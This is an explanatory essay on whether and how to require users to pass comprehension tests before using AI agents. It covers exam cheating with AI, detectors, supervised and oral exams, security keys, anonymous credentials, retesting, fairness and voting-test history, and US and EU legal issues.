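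| What goes wrong | Main defence | Main cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI supplies the answers | Supervised exams or spoken follow-up questions | Travel, staff time and stress |
| Earlier candidates leak the questions | Many scenarios with changing details | Writing and trying out more questions |
| A paid stand-in takes the test | Identity checks at the exam | Loss of privacy |
| Several people share one account | A physical key for signing in | Lockouts when people lose the key |
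| Knowledge fades, or the product changes | Retesting | Users' time |

### Answers from another AI

A written test that people take at home may measure only how good their chatbot is. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 980 mock questions for the CFA charter, one of the credentials the SEC may soon accept from investors. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on the second. ChatGPT failed both levels in 2023. Gemini 3.0 Pro also scored 92% on the third level's free-text questions, although another model marked those. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) notes that leading models have passed all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Many of these models are a year or more old,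 so today's models would easily pass a short quiz about AI agents.

Cheating can make a weak gate much worse. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, a test with a correlation of 0.2 stopped 166 harmful users and wrongly blocked 1,834 safe ones, or 11 for each harmful user. Suppose that 80% of the harmful users who were stopped now pass by using an AI's answers, but only 40% of the safe users who were blocked do, because careless people are more willing to cheat. The gate then stops 33 harmful users and blocks 1,100 safe ones, or 33 for each harmful user.

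A class at Brown University shows how little an unsupervised score may reveal. In spring 2026, an economics professor set a take-home midterm, grew suspicious of the high marks and announced a supervised final. Topaz and Bahl analysed the results of the 59 students who finished the course in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). The average score fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.06. In two bodies of research from before modern AI assistants, supervised and unsupervised scores had correlated at 0.58 and 0.59. Topaz and Bahl point out that a final on very different material could also have produced the low correlation, and that the scores can't identify which students cheated, if any did. Likewise, a bank with suspiciously good quiz results couldn't tell from the scores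 which customers had cheated, so it couldn't fairly take access away from any particular one.

AI companies could make their models refuse to help with the quiz. *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that several Chinese companies suspended features such as photo recognition during the national university entrance exam in June 2025. Suspending features is practical for one exam on fixed dates, but much harder for a quiz that customers take at any hour. A customer could also turn to a model whose maker hasn't agreed to take part.

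### Detectors and human markers

Software that detects AI-written text has improved, but it doesn't solve this problem. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors on 642 summaries of academic papers. The detectors flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, before people could have used a chatbot, but they flagged 38% to 80% of the versions that an AI had only polished. When the researchers ran the AI's rewrites through software that disguises AI text, the detectors missed more than 96% of them. Someone who wrote her own answer and had a chatbot correct the grammar would therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who had a chatbot write the answer and then disguised it.

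Quiz answers are also too short for AI detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, suggests at least 300 words. The technician's two answers about the database totaled 50 words. Detectors may also make more errors on short texts by people who, like him, are still learning English. In a 2023 study that *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do much better, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds low false-positive rates for two leading ones.

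People are also unreliable at detecting AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 quiz answers came from an AI, markers this accurate would catch 57 of them and wrongly flag 324 answers written by people.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not confirm which person wrote an answer, which is what a gate needs to establish. *Who Wrote This?* distinguishes between classifying a text and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. If the technician's cousin wrote his answers, a detector would correctly report that they were written by a human.

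### The return to test centres

Many examination bodies have brought candidates back into supervised rooms. ACCA, a global accountancy body, has required nearly all candidates to use test centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centres, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. The Law School Admission Council moved the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, to in-person testing in August. People who have certain medical needs or live more than 180 miles from a centre can still take it at home under live human supervision, ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports.

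Before the change, 40% of LSAT candidates sat the test remotely, but they accounted for a majority of the scores held for investigation, according to Tipping the Scales' *Remote LSAT Ending Due to Cheating Concerns* (2026). Remote candidates were therefore at least one and a half times as likely as in-person candidates to have a score held. The council also holds scores over technical problems, so this difference isn't a measure of cheating.

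In England, the exam regulator Ofqual told exam boards on November 18, 2026 that it is increasingly hard to establish whether unsupervised work is entirely the student's own. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) promises proposals to change coursework in A-level history and English. Ofqual also expects staff to be trained by summer 2027 to spot wearable devices.

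A supervised room doesn't stop all cheating. The top scorer in South Korea's 2026 tax accountant exam, who answered 159 of 160 first-stage questions correctly, admitted in November that he had used a hidden camera and an AI tool, according to Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*. American centres run by Prometric use metal detectors and inspect candidates' glasses, and those for the medical school entrance test also scan palms, which makes it harder to send a stand-in. Han (2026), in *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, notes that it is still unclear whether such checks can reliably catch AI-enabled glasses as these come to look more like ordinary ones.

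Strict supervision also has drawbacks. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reported that one ACCA student complained of a 280-mile round trip. South Korea decided to inspect the glasses of every student at its university entrance exam, and its education minister resigned days later after a backlash against the anti-AI measures (Jeyaretnam (2026), in *South Korean Education Minister Resigns After Backlash Toward Anti-AI Measures*). Testing companies offer remote supervision as an alternative. Wallace Dalrymple of the testing company PSI argues that layers of security can make it trustworthy (Dalrymple (2026), in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*), but PSI has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

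Requiring users to visit a test centre would be excessive for a payments agent with a $20 weekly limit. It seems more reasonable for people who want to use AI to attack power grids, even if they have permission to do so. Their exam should also have them supervise an agent on a computer, because a paper exam can't show whether they would stop the agent in time.

### Spoken follow-up questions

An examiner who asks "Why?" can often tell whether a candidate understands an answer or has memorised it. Oral exams used to be too expensive for large groups, but a voice AI can now conduct them. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes using one to examine 73 New York University students in two groups. The AI asked each student about their own project and then about a case study. Three language models marked the transcript, compared their reasons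 and revised their marks, and a person reviewed the cases on which the models still disagreed.

At ordinary prices, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, compared with roughly $25 for two human examiners. A five-minute conversation about a payments agent might therefore cost around 55 cents. About two-thirds of the students who answered a survey felt the exam tested what they understood. But 83% of respondents in the first group found it more stressful than a written exam, as did 63% in the second group, who took it after the researchers had fixed several faults. International students said they sometimes knew the material but struggled to explain it in English under pressure. The technician might have the same trouble, so he should be able to type his answers instead.

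One of those faults could have made it easy for students to warn their friends which case study to expect. The researchers had told the AI to choose one at random from eight, but in one week it chose the same one in six of seven exams. Having ordinary software choose the case fixed this. Random choice doesn't keep questions secret for long, though. If 30 people each receive two random scenarios from a set of 30 and post them online, about 87% of the scenarios will be public. Changing the details and asking follow-up questions helps, because candidates then have to apply the answer to a new situation, and anyone who rehearses enough to handle any follow-up has learned the material.

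Ipeirotis and Rizakos required students to record themselves on a webcam, which discourages them from having a helper in the room. They admit they can't fully prevent a second AI from feeding a student answers during the exam. They also haven't compared the AI's scores with those of experts who hadn't seen them, so the exam's accuracy is still uncertain.

### Tying access to a physical key

A supervised exam establishes who passed, but somebody else may use the account later. OpenAI's cyber programme addresses this by requiring individual members to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that they plug into a computer or tap against a phone.

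The key creates two linked numbers when its owner registers it. It gives OpenAI the public number and keeps the private one inside the device. At each login, OpenAI sends a random challenge, the owner touches the key, and the key signs the challenge together with the website's address. OpenAI checks the signature with the public number. A thief can't log in with a stolen password alone, and a signature captured by a fake website won't work on the real one.

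OpenAI tightened the rule in steps. On April 30, 2026, it announced in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* that individual members using the most permissive models would need stronger account security from June 1. They could set this up with passkeys stored in software. OpenAI then announced that members would need a hardware-backed passkey from September 1, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It later gave existing members until October 1. Those who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but with standard access.

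People who lose a key can sign in with another method they have registered. If they have none left, they must use a recovery key (a code they saved during setup) and then wait 48 hours. OpenAI warns that anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't reset it. Losing a key doesn't automatically end a member's trusted access, but a member who removes a lost key from her account and has no other qualifying key can lose her approval, and then has to verify her identity and apply again. Registering two physical keys from the start makes sense, because a security researcher responding to an attack can't wait two days.

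The key protects against theft much better than against lending. A member can give a colleague the key and its PIN, and OpenAI will see a valid login. A bank could ask for a face scan at each login, but that would be intrusive for everyone, and a willing customer could still sign in and then hand over the computer.

### Proving a pass without giving a name

If every company ran its own supervised test, users would have to take the same exam many times. With a digital credential, they could take it once. An examiner would sign a statement that the holder had passed, and any company could check the signature. An ordinary certificate would also show the holder's name, which she may not want to give to a companion chatbot, for example.

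One solution is a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The examiner publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then $d$, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, gives back the original number. After the bank customer passes and shows her identity document, her phone picks a random serial number $m$ and disguises it with another random number $r$. The examiner signs the disguised number, and her phone removes the disguise:

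$$(m\,r^e)^d \equiv m^d\,r \pmod n, \qquad s \equiv m^d\,r \cdot r^{-1} \equiv m^d \pmod n$$

A company accepts the credential if $s^e$ leaves the remainder $m$ when divided by $n$. For a small example, let $n=55$, $e=3$, $d=27$, $m=2$ and $r=3$. The examiner receives 54 and returns 54, and the phone turns this into $s=18$. The signature is valid because $18^3 = 5{,}832$, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. The examiner never saw the 2, so it can't later find out where she used the credential. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add further protections against forgery.

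If she showed the same serial number to two companies, they could compare records and recognise her. To prevent this, her phone could collect a separate credential for each company, or use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid signature without revealing it. The examiner could use a different signing key for each test and each quarter, so a company learns only that she passed the payments test in late 2026.

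The issuer has to check identities in person or with nearly as much care, and every participating company has to trust the issuer's exam. As with the investor exam, a single independent examiner would suit this role best. The privacy benefit depends on the product. A bank already knows its customer's name, so a nameless certificate would add little privacy there.

Lending a credential is harder to prevent when nobody knows the holder's name. A holder could give her phone to her son, and storing the credential in a security key would stop him from copying it but not from borrowing it. Companies could allow only one account per credential and look for unusual activity, but this would somewhat reduce the privacy that the system was meant to protect.

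Cancelling a credential is also difficult. South Korea's finance ministry can move to suspend the tax accountant's qualification because it knows his name. With a blind signature, an examiner that discovered a fraud couldn't tell companies which serial number to reject. It could issue credentials that last a month and refuse to renew the cheat's, but he would keep access until his current one expired. With more elaborate cryptography, a phone can prove that its credential isn't on a list of cancelled ones. Even so, a company that bans a customer for misuse couldn't warn other companies about her unless the system let them link her accounts.

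### Retesting

A valid credential may also certify knowledge that its holder no longer has. Suppose that half of the people who know a fact forget it every $H$ months, and that each retest, with corrections, brings everyone back to full knowledge. If people retest every $T$ months, the average share who know the fact is:

$$\bar{K} = \frac{1-2^{-T/H}}{(T/H)\ln 2}$$

If users forget half of their remaining knowledge each year, they retain an average of 85% between tests taken every six months, 72% between yearly tests and only 14% between tests taken every ten years, the interval proposed for the investor exam. People who use their knowledge will forget more slowly, so an active user probably needs fewer retests than someone who returns after a long break.

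A change in the product is a better reason to retest users than a fixed schedule. OpenAI will remove its GPT-5.5-Cyber model from its API on February 1, 2027, and tells customers to move to a newer model before then. If a new model can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't, users need to answer a question about that capability but don't have to repeat the whole exam. An occasional unannounced question could also expose a shared account, because a borrower may not know what the account's owner learned.

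### When the user is another agent

Suppose the bank customer now has her general assistant, also an AI agent, instruct the payments agent for her. If the bank sends its comprehension test to the assistant, the assistant will probably get full marks, and the bank will learn nothing about what the customer understands.

Access can already be tied to software rather than a person. Companies that use OpenAI's cyber models through its API get access for a project, so a program with that project's credentials can use the approved models. An employee may have passed every check when the company set up the project but since left the company.

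The bank needs to know whether the assistant does its job safely, and whether a person knows enough to set its limits and step in. The bank should test the assistant's behaviour, for example by sending it fake invoices, since correct answers to questions about them wouldn't show that it rejects them in practice. The 
person tested should be the one who can still change the outcome. At the travel company, the boss ordered the migration and the office manager started the agent, but the technician decides whether to delete the old database, so that step should depend on his understanding. The office manager still needs to understand which files she is letting the agent read.

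Passing a task along shouldn't widen anyone's permissions. If the customer has passed only the test for small payments to companies she has paid before, her assistant should get at most that permission, and so should any agent it hires:

$$P_{\text{hired agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{assistant}} \subseteq P_{\text{customer}}$$

For a larger payment, the bank could send a question directly to the customer's phone and require her to touch her security key. The touch would show that somebody was there, but she could still ask the assistant what to answer. If the assistant pays bills while she sleeps, her understanding can protect her only through the limits she set beforehand. The bank should therefore test whether she understands those limits and cap the amount she could lose.

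## Weighing who is shut out and who carries the blame

A cap on payments limits what the bank customer can lose even if she has understood nothing, so a test needs further benefits to justify turning people away. The best argument for a test is that it could protect people who never chose to use the AI. If the office manager's agent deletes the travel company's bookings, families will arrive at their hotels and find they have no rooms. Gulf News' *Do we need “licence” to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?* argues for a licence partly because it would protect society as well as users. A test does little to prevent deliberate harm, for which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends vetting users' identity and trustworthiness, much as banks do.

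A gate could also make consent more meaningful. OpenAI has argued in court that a ChatGPT user agreed to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). But people can accept a policy without reading it. OpenAI would have a much stronger claim that she agreed if she had first had to explain who might see her prompts. The time a test takes may also stop someone from hastily giving an agent unrestricted access to a company's files.

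Opponents reply that people shouldn't need permission to look things up. EFF points out that a 17-year-old can borrow a library book or read Wikipedia without a parent's consent, and sees no reason to treat asking a chatbot the same question differently. Libraries don't test adult borrowers either. EFF also warns that activists, undocumented people and survivors of abuse avoid services that demand identification, and that only the largest companies can afford to check everybody. These objections are about age checks, but they apply equally to a test that records names.

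Others fear that narrow restrictions will expand. Molly Buckley writes on Techdirt that supporters of age checks first said they were aimed at pornography, and that states now want to ban young people from social media. Pamela Rutledge, in Cyberwise's *AI Driver's Ed*, likes the comparison with driving but draws the opposite lesson: "Restrictions don't teach judgment." An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *We must invest in human resilience infrastructure* complains that restriction has become a substitute for education.

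Supporters have a decent answer to the complaint about education, because a test with feedback is itself a lesson that many people would otherwise skip. Their answer to EFF is weaker when the product is a chatbot, since someone who fails the test loses a source of information. Someone who fails the test for a payments agent loses only a convenience and can still pay their own bills.

### Who fails

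Tests of understanding also measure reading, schooling and fluency. In an international survey in 2023, 28% of American adults scored at or below the lowest of five numbered literacy levels, so at best they could find a fact in a short, simple text. Many of them would struggle with a written quiz about payments, however much they knew about fraud. In the South African vaccine research, open questions, which seem to measure understanding better, also favoured people with more schooling.

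*Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (Finke, Howe and Huston, 2017) found that scores on a financial quiz fell by about one percentage point a year after age 60, but people's confidence in their financial decisions did not. This complicates the complaint that a test would discriminate against older people. Some would fail because of small print or a time limit, which the examiner should fix, but others would fail because they had become easier to defraud without noticing it.

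The South African genetics study, which compared people with and without schizophrenia, gives the clearest measure of a gap and of how to close it. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb to detect possible discrimination by race, sex or ethnicity, which compares the pass rates of two groups:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pass rate of the lower group}}{\text{pass rate of the higher group}}$$

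A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. This rule doesn't cover disability, but it is a useful benchmark here. The ratio was 0.67 on the first attempt and 0.95 after a nurse had corrected people's mistakes once, so a provider that allowed only one attempt would have created most of the inequality.

Other tests make allowances in advance. Applicants for American citizenship who are at least 65 and have been permanent residents for 20 years study 20 civics questions instead of the full list, and can answer in their own language. People whose disability prevents them from learning the material can ask for an exemption. That is reasonable for citizenship, but exempting a vulnerable customer from a payments test would leave her with an AI agent she can't supervise. A low payment limit, or a relative who approves payments with her, would serve her better.

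Allowances can also create opportunities for cheating. Britain withdrew interpreters and foreign-language voiceovers from its driving theory test in 2014, partly because some interpreters had been giving candidates the answers. A recorded translation that nobody in the room can alter seems better than making everyone take the test in English.

Time is another barrier. The AI Driver's Licence would take five to twelve hours, so someone who gives up work at $15 an hour would lose $75 to $180 in wages, before any fee.

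### Literacy tests for American voters

The history of voting in the United States shows how badly examiners can misuse a comprehension test when they want some people to fail. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters either to read a section of the constitution or, when an official read it aloud, to understand it or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. Other southern states adopted similar rules. The official chose the section and judged the answer, usually without having to give reasons.

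The Supreme Court described the results in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). One Mississippi registrar rejected six Black university graduates, three of whom had master's degrees. In Louisiana, a white applicant satisfied the registrar by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as an interpretation of the state constitution. Officials gave Black applicants obscure passages, while white applicants got easy ones and help with the answers. Only 6.4% of Mississippi's voting-age Black residents were registered in 1964.

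Courts were slow to object. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld North Carolina's literacy test, reasoning that a state could apply such a test fairly to everyone. In 1965 it called Louisiana's interpretation test "not a test but a trap" and struck it down because the law gave registrars no standard to follow. But suing one county at a time left officials free to invent another test.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended voting tests in every state or county that had used one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. It also sent federal examiners to register voters. By 1967 almost 60% of Black Mississippians of voting age were registered, though registration drives contributed too. Congress extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975.

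*Gaston County v. United States* (1969) is the most relevant of these cases to AI. The North Carolina county wanted to bring back its literacy test for voters and promised to apply it fairly. The Supreme Court refused because the county had for decades given Black children worse schools, so even an impartial test would have punished them for their poorer education. A bank with honest examiners and a well-written quiz could also end up refusing its AI agent mostly to people who had a poor education.

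Discretion is also a danger in both situations. A language model that decides whether an answer is "good enough" has about as much freedom as a registrar had. The models that marked down non-native phrasing did so despite instructions to ignore it. A fixed rubric, a recorded reason for every mark and an appeal to someone outside the organization would all have made the registrars' abuses harder.

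The comparison with voting is limited because voting protects people's other rights, and those whom the tests excluded couldn't vote out the officials who ran them. A bank customer can usually take her money to another bank. An unsafe vote is also hard to define, whereas a transfer to a fraudster causes a measurable loss. If people came to need an AI agent to apply for jobs or claim benefits, failing a test would harm them much more, and the comparison would be closer.

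American employment law suggests a standard for less fundamental opportunities. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they predicted job performance. The court ruled against the company without finding that it meant to discriminate. An employer that reserved its best AI tools, and the promotions that depend on them, for staff who passed a quiz could face a similar claim. It would then need evidence that the quiz predicts job performance, and almost nobody has yet collected evidence of that kind.

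### How a US court might treat a required test

The First Amendment limits American governments' power to restrict speech, and it protects people's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Having to pass a comprehension test is a much greater burden than having to return a card.

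The law is still unsettled on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the best-known case, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son talked with a Character.AI chatbot and then killed himself. The judge declined to dismiss the lawsuit on First Amendment grounds, and it later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). TechFreedom, a think tank, believes the output deserves protection. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, focuses on the user, who chooses words to express a thought or seek information. FIRE's argument is safer because it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's output counts as speech.

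If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends heavily on how closely judges examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve a compelling aim, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important aim and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

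Texas won because states may keep such material from children, and checking ages is an ordinary way to do it. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the court regarded the burden on adults as incidental because they keep their access once they prove their age. A comprehension test, by contrast, would deny adults who fail it access to material that is lawful for everyone. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, argues that the ruling is narrow in any case. The law covers only sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

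Part of the Texas case suggests that compulsory lessons could face legal trouble too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, the trial judge found the law's mandatory health warnings unconstitutional, and nobody appealed that part to the Supreme Court. A state that wrote the questions and the approved answers would likewise be making companies deliver its message.

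Later rulings on young people's access have gone both ways:

- In June 2026 a federal appeals court let Texas enforce age checks and parental consent in app stores. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on July 6, in orders of one sentence each (ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026)).
- Another appeals court sided with Ohio's social media law the same month, a decision that Mike Masnick attributed on Techdirt to "moral panic". NetChoice, a technology trade group, plans to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).
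- A judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules for social media but left in place a dashboard that lets parents see a child's posts, as MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports.
- In February 2026 a judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s (Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

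States generally have more freedom to protect children than adults, and they still lost two of these four cases. Courts would probably strike down a required test for adults who want to use an ordinary chatbot, especially since the state would struggle to show that the test prevents harm. A test for using an agent that moves money has a better chance of surviving, because payments are conduct as much as speech and the state could still let people ask the same agent questions without taking the test.

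The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from setting its own test, so OpenAI can suspend whom it likes, subject to contracts and other laws. A government order to exclude someone can raise a First Amendment problem. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account itself, but objected that barring the man from ChatGPT for all purposes would go too far. Public universities are also part of government, but CU Boulder's course is unlikely to raise the same problem because students who skip it can still use the public version of ChatGPT.

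### Disability and data protection

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires banks and many other businesses to make reasonable changes for disabled customers. For a quiz, this could mean more time, a spoken answer or software that reads the questions aloud. American courts disagree on whether the Act binds a company that exists only online. In the EU, accessibility rules have covered consumer banking and online shopping since June 2025.

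An accommodation should change how the bank measures understanding without lowering the understanding it requires. A dyslexic customer can have the question about changed bank details read aloud, but she still has to say that she would ring the electricity company.

European privacy law gives people rights over their answers. After Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. So the office manager could normally ask for a copy of what she wrote and how the model marked it, though she couldn't use her right to correct data to change a wrong answer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Losing a payments agent may not be serious enough to count, but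 losing a tool that her job requires might be, and then she should be able to have a person review the result.

The provider also has to decide how long to keep the answers. Appeals require the full transcript, and researchers need scores to find out whether the test predicts anything. But a transcript may reveal a learning disability or poor memory. In a related case, EFF expects records of teenagers' chats to attract hackers and people bringing lawsuits. A sensible compromise would be to delete the transcript once the time for an appeal has passed and keep only the pass, its date and scores without names.

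### When the company points to the quiz

Tesla already uses a comprehension gate. Since April 2026, Dutch drivers have had to complete a tutorial and answer two questions before switching on its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. According to Stumpf, in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*, the first question is which picture shows the system switched on, and the second is whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is active.

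The second question may correct a dangerous belief that the car drives itself. But it doesn't test whether the driver would notice a mistake in time, and it gives Tesla a record of the driver accepting responsibility. A bank could write a similar question for its payments agent and later use the customer's answer as evidence in court.

How much that would help the company depends on the claim. Under the traditional defence of assumption of risk, someone who knew about a specific danger and freely accepted it can't recover damages. Most American states now treat such knowledge mainly as a reason to reduce the award. If the loss is $D$ and the jury assigns a share $f$ of the fault to the customer, she receives:

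$$R = D(1-f)$$

Suppose a user's agent sends $10,000 to a fraudster. If the jury puts 20% of the fault on her, she recovers $8,000. If her quiz answers show that she knew about this exact trick and the jury raises her share to 40%, she recovers $6,000. In many states, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing.

A user's knowledge doesn't excuse a badly designed product, though. American courts generally expect a manufacturer to remove a danger if it reasonably can, rather than just warn about it. In 2025 a Florida jury considered a crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The car killed a woman by the roadside and injured her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, but the jury assigned it 33% of the fault and added $200 million in punitive damages. The victims hadn't accepted any risk, so even if the driver had passed a quiz, it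 could not have bound them.

Federal law limits what a bank could gain from its quiz. A customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers depends mainly on how quickly she reports them. Carelessness doesn't increase her liability, and she can't waive this protection. But a bank might argue that she authorised the payment when she gave the agent access, and it isn't clear how courts will rule.

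In a 2025 case, a user's knowledge helped an AI company. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, had seen its disclaimers, and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false. The Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact without checking. Walters also failed to show negligence or any actual damage, so the case offers little guidance on users who are harmed by believing an error. Still, a quiz that taught every user about false answers would strengthen the defence that a reasonable user would have checked.

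OpenAI also pointed to a user's conduct when the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued it for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company's response listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" among the possible causes. According to TechSpot, OpenAI cited terms that forbid asking for advice about suicide and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act (Carrier Management (2025)).

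If Raine had passed a quiz on those terms, OpenAI could have argued that he knew the rules. But a teenager in despair isn't calmly accepting a risk, and his family could reply that the company should have ended the conversations. In another suicide case, involving a user named Shamblin, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI gave inadequate warnings even though it knew that ChatGPT's human-like design concealed its limitations (McGuireWoods, 2025). A quiz might answer the complaint about warnings, but it wouldn't change the design.

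A quiz can also hurt the company that wrote it, because each question is evidence that the company knew about the danger. If the bank lets its customer in after she gets three questions about hidden instructions wrong, her lawyer can show those answers to a jury. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that knew of a danger and gave no warning. The National Law Review reports that it is still undecided whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and expects the answer to shape every AI company's liability.

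What users understand matters less when someone other than the user sues. OpenAI is asking a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. A quiz for users would be a weak defense against that suit too, since states can enforce consumer law whatever an individual user has accepted.

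If companies could use a user's pass as a legal defence, they would have a reason to write test questions about who is responsible and leave out questions about what to do. A legislature that required a test could remove this incentive by specifying that a pass doesn't reduce the company's liability.

### Where blocked users go

Nobody has measured what people do after failing a test for access to AI, but age checks on pornography sites offer some evidence. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in American states that required these checks with searches elsewhere. Searches for Pornhub, which complied with the laws or withdrew, fell by 51%. Searches for a large competitor that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%.

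Something similar happened in Britain, where checks became compulsory on July 25, 2025. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that visits to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks, while some smaller sites with weaker controls gained visitors. The estimate overstates the fall, because people who use a VPN appear to be in another country. Neither set of figures separates children from adults who didn't want to show identification, so we can't tell from them how many children the checks protected.

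A gate can therefore increase harm by sending people somewhere worse. Let $h$ be the harm a blocked user would have caused with the original product, $h'$ the harm with the alternative, and $d$ the share of blocked users who switch. Blocking them reduces harm only if:

$$d\,h' < h$$

If 60% of the people who fail switch to an agent that causes twice as much harm per user, the total harm from this group rises by 20%. A provider can lower both numbers by offering a limited version, rather than nothing, to people who fail. Most of them would then have less reason to leave, and those who stayed would still have a spending cap.

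Tests of understanding are hard to enforce on models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a user's request until she has answered its questions. But once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can include a quiz with the model, but the user can delete it. Companies that rent out computers could require their own tests, though customers could look for a company that doesn't.

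This matters less for ordinary customers, who mostly want an app that works, than for determined people with technical skill. Even a downloaded agent has to act through somebody else's system. It can't move money without the bank or delete a cloud database without the company that hosts it, so these firms can set limits whichever model the agent uses. Limits specific to agents work only if the firm knows that an agent is acting. If the bank customer gives her password to a program on her own laptop, the bank will see an ordinary login. A limit on unusual payments would still apply, whoever appears to make them.
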